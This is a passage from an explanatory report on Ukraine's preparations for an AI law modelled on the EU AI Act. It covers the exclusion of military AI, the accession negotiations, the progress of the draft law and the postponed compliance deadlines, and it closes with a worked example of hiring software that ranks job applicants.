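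However, Ukraine did not take a leading role on the autonomous weapons resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* lists Moldova, another EU candidate, as a co-sponsor, but not Ukraine. The resolution asks states to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations", but does not start negotiations on a treaty.

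Russia voted against both resolutions, which supports the ministry's prediction that Russia would not restrict itself. The votes also undermine the ministry's solution, because a convention would meet the White Paper's concern only if Russia joined and obeyed it, and Russia opposes even these early steps. Waiting for international rules could therefore leave Ukraine without specific rules for military AI for the rest of the war.

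### One model, two buyers

The line between military and civilian AI is harder to draw when one product serves both markets. A Ukrainian company might, for example, train an image-recognition model to find people and vehicles in video, then sell one version to a drone manufacturer that supplies only the army and another to a security firm that guards shopping centres in Poland.

The AI Act does not apply to the first sale, because the purpose is exclusively military. It does apply to the second, even though the seller is Ukrainian, because the company is putting the system on the EU market. If the model only alerts a guard that somebody has climbed a fence, the Act will probably impose few or no duties. If the security firm uses it to compare shoppers' faces with a watchlist, it becomes a remote biometric identification system, which is high-risk. The company would then have to meet all the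 Act's duties for high-risk systems, and data protection law might still forbid the use. If the security firm's sites were in Ukraine, the Act's duties would not apply until Ukraine passed its own version of the law.

The company could not simply reuse its military testing. The Act requires the training data for a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people it will be used on, and drone footage of soldiers in trenches is poorly suited to training a system to recognise shoppers. Some of the battlefield data may also be secret and therefore difficult to document for a civilian assessor.

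Recital 24 also addresses systems that have both military and civilian uses, or whose use changes. If the company markets a single product for both purposes, the Act applies to it, although the army can still use it for defence without being bound by the Act. If the security firm acquires the drone version and uses it to guard a warehouse, the Act covers that use too, and the firm must ensure that the system complies.

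Such cases could become common. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies build separate autonomous functions to work across many kinds of drones and turrets. Such components may also be easy to adapt for civilian products. The draft plan by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation includes new export controls and licensing by December 2028 to help companies sell defence products on civilian and allied markets.

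### What Ionan has said about military AI

Ionan does not seem to have commented publicly on the defence exclusion. Her closest remarks are in GovInsider's *What Ukraine’s battlefield testbed teaches us about global defence collaboration*, an interview from around August 2025, when she was advising Fedorov at the digital ministry. She said that Brave1 aimed to make new defence technology more accessible to Ukrainian soldiers and had distributed over 2.2 billion hryvnia through 550 grants. The article also paraphrases her as naming AI for battlefield decisions as a focus of international cooperation.

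In the same interview, Ionan said that Ukraine prioritized technologies with both civilian and military uses. She did not discuss which rules should apply when a product moves between the two markets. She also said that experimentation was "not reckless" in extraordinary circumstances and that "the greatest danger lies in doing nothing", but she was talking about innovation in general, not autonomous weapons.

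Ionan's documented links to military AI are her work representing Brave1 abroad and her later role advising the defence minister. Both began after the ministry published the White Paper, so they are not evidence that she helped decide to exclude military AI from the civilian rules.

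## From voluntary preparation to a law modelled on the EU AI Act

The accession process is now pushing the ministry from voluntary tools towards a binding law. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and Ukrainian companies would have to follow it from the day Ukraine joined. The EU therefore wants a matching law and a regulator in place before then.

### How the Chapter 10 negotiations work

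The talks are mostly about whether Ukraine has adopted EU law and can enforce it, although Ukraine can ask for extra time on particular rules.

The process starts with screening, in which the European Commission compares the candidate's laws with the acquis, chapter by chapter, and reports on what is missing. The EU then sets benchmarks, the conditions for closing each chapter. Taras Kachka, the deputy prime minister for European integration, explained the Chapter 10 benchmarks to parliament's digital committee on 30 June 2026, according to the committee's transcript. Both of the chapter's two benchmarks mention AI. One requires Ukraine to bring its laws on AI, telecoms, cybersecurity, data and several other subjects into line with the acquis. The other requires it to show that it has the administrative capacity to enforce them. The voluntary code satisfies neither, and an AI law without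 a working regulator would satisfy only the first.

Chapter 10 belongs to the third of six clusters, groups of chapters that the EU opens together. Every member state must agree before a cluster can open. Hungary, the last to object to this one, lifted its veto after Ukraine passed a law on the education rights of national minorities, according to the news report *ЕС открыл 2 и 3 кластеры для переговоров о вступлении Украины*. Talks on the cluster opened on 13 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Enlargement* (2026). Kachka had expected them to open in the summer.

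Kachka told the committee that Ukraine must meet interim benchmarks on the rule of law and corruption before it can close Chapter 10, even if its digital laws are ready sooner. Albania took two years to meet them, he said. In the scenario he considered realistic, Ukraine closes all its chapters and signs an accession treaty in 2028, then joins in 2030.

### Ionan's part in the negotiations

Ionan's best-documented contribution to aligning Ukraine's digital rules with the EU's was her role in the screening of Chapter 10. According to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Digital Drive Moves EU Accession Forward*, she chaired the Ukrainian side of the two-day session in Brussels, while Olha Stefanishyna, then deputy prime minister, led the delegation. The article is undated, but Ionan was still deputy minister, so the session took place before she left that post in May 2025. To prepare for it, the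 ministry and other government bodies reviewed around 120 EU acts and wrote more than 120 pages of answers to a Commission questionnaire. The session covered 14 areas, including AI, on which Bornyakov presented Ukraine's progress.

The work mattered because the EU based its benchmarks on the screening. Kachka said the Commission had rated Ukraine's existing digital rules quite well, and that the only areas where Ukraine had no legislation were those where the EU's own acts were very new. AI is one of those areas.

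Ionan has argued only briefly for harmonisation. After the screening she said that digital transformation "can become a key driver of Ukraine's EU accession" and that her team remained committed to building "a European, digital Ukraine". She was arguing that Ukraine's digital progress will help it join the EU, not that EU digital rules are good for the country. She does not seem to have argued in public that the AI Act would be good for Ukraine.

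Roaming, which the screening also covered, shows what such an argument could look like. Ukraine asked for early entry to "Roam Like at Home", the EU scheme that lets travellers use their phones abroad at domestic prices. Kachka told the committee that the scheme requires full compliance with EU rules, and that Ukraine could integrate fully into the EU's telecoms and digital markets before becoming a member. Copying some EU rules can therefore benefit Ukrainians before accession, although nobody has offered a comparable deal for AI.

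### The steps from July 2025 to June 2026

In July 2025 the ministry began a partnership with the EU4Digital Facility, a programme supported by the Commission, to help it write the AI Act into Ukrainian law and design the bodies to enforce it. More than 150 people from parliament, government, business and universities attended the first workshops on 7 October, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *AI regulation* (2025). The ministry also gave new dates for its two stages, with a culture of self-regulation due by 2027 and legislation adapted to EU standards by 2030.

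On 24 October, Ukraine attended its first high-level meeting of the European AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. The Commission had made it an observer, so it could join the discussions. Its delegation asked for help with the sandbox and with setting up regulatory institutions, according to *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2025). Ukraine had requested observer status in March 2025, when Ionan was still responsible for European integration, but the ministry did not name the officials behind the request.

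The Commission gave Ukraine its accession conditions for all clusters in March 2026, including the one on AI law, sud.ua reported. On 1 April the government approved the national programme for adapting Ukrainian law, which assigns measures to each benchmark. Kachka told the committee that the programme's target date for the AI law was December 2028, but that he would welcome an earlier one.

A working group of more than 100 people first met in June 2026 under parliament's digital committee. It included members of parliament, officials, NGOs and Ukrainian and foreign experts. The ministry said that Ukraine was "ready for clear legislative rules" and that the group would write the law during 2026, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law* (2026).

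### Where the draft law stands

24 Канал, citing parliament's website, reported that by 8 September the group had worked through two sections of the bill, totalling 15 articles. One section sets out general principles and would ban manipulative techniques, predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, and recognising emotions in workplaces and schools. It would also ban real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for security and policing. These bans closely follow the AI Act. 24 Канал's list does not include social scoring, which the Act also prohibits, but the outlet may have left it out.

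The other section divides supervision between a digital regulator, which would oversee general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots), and existing regulators, which would cover their own fields, such as the National Bank for finance. In September the group was working on a third section, on high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and justice. The group was also paying special attention to defence, which the White Paper had proposed leaving unregulated. 24 Канал did not report whether the group intended to regulate military AI or to write an explicit exemption.

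The group does not seem to have published a complete draft since. A full text called *Проєкт Закону України «Про штучний інтелект»* appeared online in May 2026, before the group first met, and seems to be one author's proposal. The government's action plan requires the ministry to submit a bill to the Cabinet in the last quarter of 2026, according to a study of AI legislation by parliament's Research Service. The high-risk section was still unfinished in September, so the ministry will struggle to submit a thorough bill on time.

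The ministry wants a draft in 2026, the adaptation programme sets December 2028 as the target for the law, and 2030 is the ministry's outer limit for the whole legislative stage. An official at the June committee meeting said that parliament could pass a law sooner, but that the government had also allowed time to create a regulator and to hire and train staff.

The government wants to build a single digital regulator around the existing telecoms regulator. In June it had not decided whether this regulator would also cover AI, but the September draft gives the regulator a role. Lithuania has already made its communications regulator responsible for supervising the AI market. Volodymyr Ariev, an opposition member of the committee, asked why the government would not start with the single regulator. He feared that it would otherwise create several bodies and have to merge them later.

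Another obstacle is Ukraine's data protection law, which dates from 2010. When the Research Service wrote its study, a bill based on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had passed only its first reading. The service warned that without this reform, Ukraine could have an AI law that formally matches EU law but protects people poorly. It recommended updating data protection law before introducing the AI law, or at least at the same time.

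### Does Ukraine have to copy the Act?

The ministry argues that following the Act closely helps Ukraine join the EU and helps Ukrainian companies sell there. Kachka also thinks Ukraine should aim for full compliance because Chapter 10 is one of the chapters it can close fastest. He compared accession to a game in which a player needs a certain score, preferably 100%, to reach the next level.

Fedorov sounded much less willing in June 2025. "We definitely won't adopt European acts word for word", he said at a public event, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025). He argued that Ukraine lacked the kind of developed AI market that needs strict regulation, and that its rules should take account of competition and freedom. He accepted that companies needed some legal framework, but said Ukraine still had time to adopt the EU's acts and was not rushing.

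The cost of compliance is a better reason for lighter rules than the small size of the market. A biased program harms the applicants it rejects however few AI companies Ukraine has, and the program may well be foreign. Stanislav Yukhymenko, a researcher at the Institute for Economic Research and Policy Consulting in Kyiv, assumes that 10–15% of Ukrainian AI companies will develop high-risk systems. He estimates their total costs at tens of millions of euros over three to five years, according to European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026). Ukraine has just over 240 AI companies, so roughly 24 to 36 firms would pay at least half a million euros each. Few startups could afford that, although the estimate is only as reliable as the assumed share.

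Taken literally, Fedorov's position does not conflict with accession. The AI Act lets each country choose its supervisory authorities and, within limits, its penalties. A candidate country also has some freedom over when its provisions take effect. Kachka told the committee that Ukraine could have its own model as long as it fitted the EU's "socket".

But the two positions would conflict if Ukraine, for example, took hiring software off the high-risk list or dropped the duty to test it. A law with either change would not meet the benchmark on legislation. Even if the EU overlooked the difference, the lighter rules would last only until the day of accession, when the AI Act would override them.

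Fedorov's remark about having time suggests he was arguing mostly about pace. The ministry's language has moved closer to Kachka's since Fedorov left in January 2026. In June, the ministry said the new law "synchronizes our field with EU rules". Some members of parliament still want more freedom. Kira Rudyk asked Kachka whether the Commission now accepted that the AI Act had gone too far. He replied that he had received no clear guidance beyond the public debate, and expected the EU's deregulation to replace one set of rules with another.

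### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU has since postponed the Act's most demanding duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). When negotiators reached the provisional deal on the amendment, the Council said the deal would help companies by "reducing recurring administrative costs", in a statement that the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York republished as *AI*.

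With the postponement, a Ukrainian law passed in December 2028 would come 12 months after the EU's duties for hiring software begin, instead of 28. Yukhymenko, writing in January when the delay was still a proposal, saw it as a chance to implement the Act "without haste".

Ukraine has less spare time than this suggests, because the EU has not postponed the benchmarks. To close Chapter 10 in 2028, Ukraine needs a regulator that can already show some capacity to enforce the law, so a law passed that December would come too late. Companies will also need time to adapt. The Kyiv lawyers Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026), in *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, expect some provisions to take effect only after a transitional period, as in the EU. The AI Act originally gave makers of hiring software two years. Two years from December 2028 would end in December 2030. Ukraine hopes to be an EU member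 by then, in which case the AI Act would apply anyway.

So Ukraine must either pass the law well before its official target or give companies less time than the EU did. Passing it early is also risky, because the EU may amend the Act again. Viktoriia Podhorna, another member of the committee, warned that rules written for 2028 could be out of date by then and suggested that Ukraine change its law in step with the EU.

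### Example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company in Lviv sells recruiters software that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The company trained it on past hiring decisions, and it learned to mark down applicants with career gaps. In Ukraine that would hurt many mothers, as well as veterans returning to civilian work.

If the company sells only to Ukrainian employers today, no AI law applies to it. *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine*, by the international law firm CMS, lists the older laws that do, above all the 2010 data protection law, which the parliamentary human rights commissioner supervises. Under that law, the employer needs a legal basis for processing the CVs. The law's protection from automated decisions may not help applicants much, because the software only ranks them and a recruiter formally makes the decision. Hiring discrimination is also illegal, but applicants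 who don't know that software ranked them will find it hard to prove. No AI-specific rule requires the company to check for the problem with career gaps before it sells the product.

If the company sells to an employer in Germany, the AI Act applies. The Act's bans are already in force, so the company could not add a feature that reads applicants' emotions in video interviews. The German employer also has to follow the GDPR and will probably write some of the GDPR's requirements into the contract.

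The high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor preparatory work, but never those that profile people, as this one does. The company will have to:

- manage the system's risks and check its training data for bias, which should reveal the problem with career gaps;
- keep technical documentation and make the system log its operation;
- design the system so that a recruiter can understand and overrule its rankings;
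- assess its own compliance, register the system in an EU database and appoint a representative in the EU;
- monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents.

The company does not need an outside body to certify hiring software. If it breaks these rules, it faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for a small or medium-sized firm). The German employer will also have duties, such as telling applicants about the system and assigning a trained person to oversee it. Systems on the market before December 2027 are exempt from most of these duties until their design changes significantly. That gives the company a reason to launch early, but frequent updates may soon end the exemption.

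A Ukrainian law that copied the Act would extend the same protection to applicants in Ukraine. If the company already sold in Germany, it could reuse most of its tests and documents, so the law would cost it little extra. A competitor that sold only in Ukraine would have to pay the full cost of compliance. Until Ukraine joined the EU, the company would still need its EU registration and representative for German sales. After that, the AI Act itself would govern both markets, and the company would no longer need the representative.
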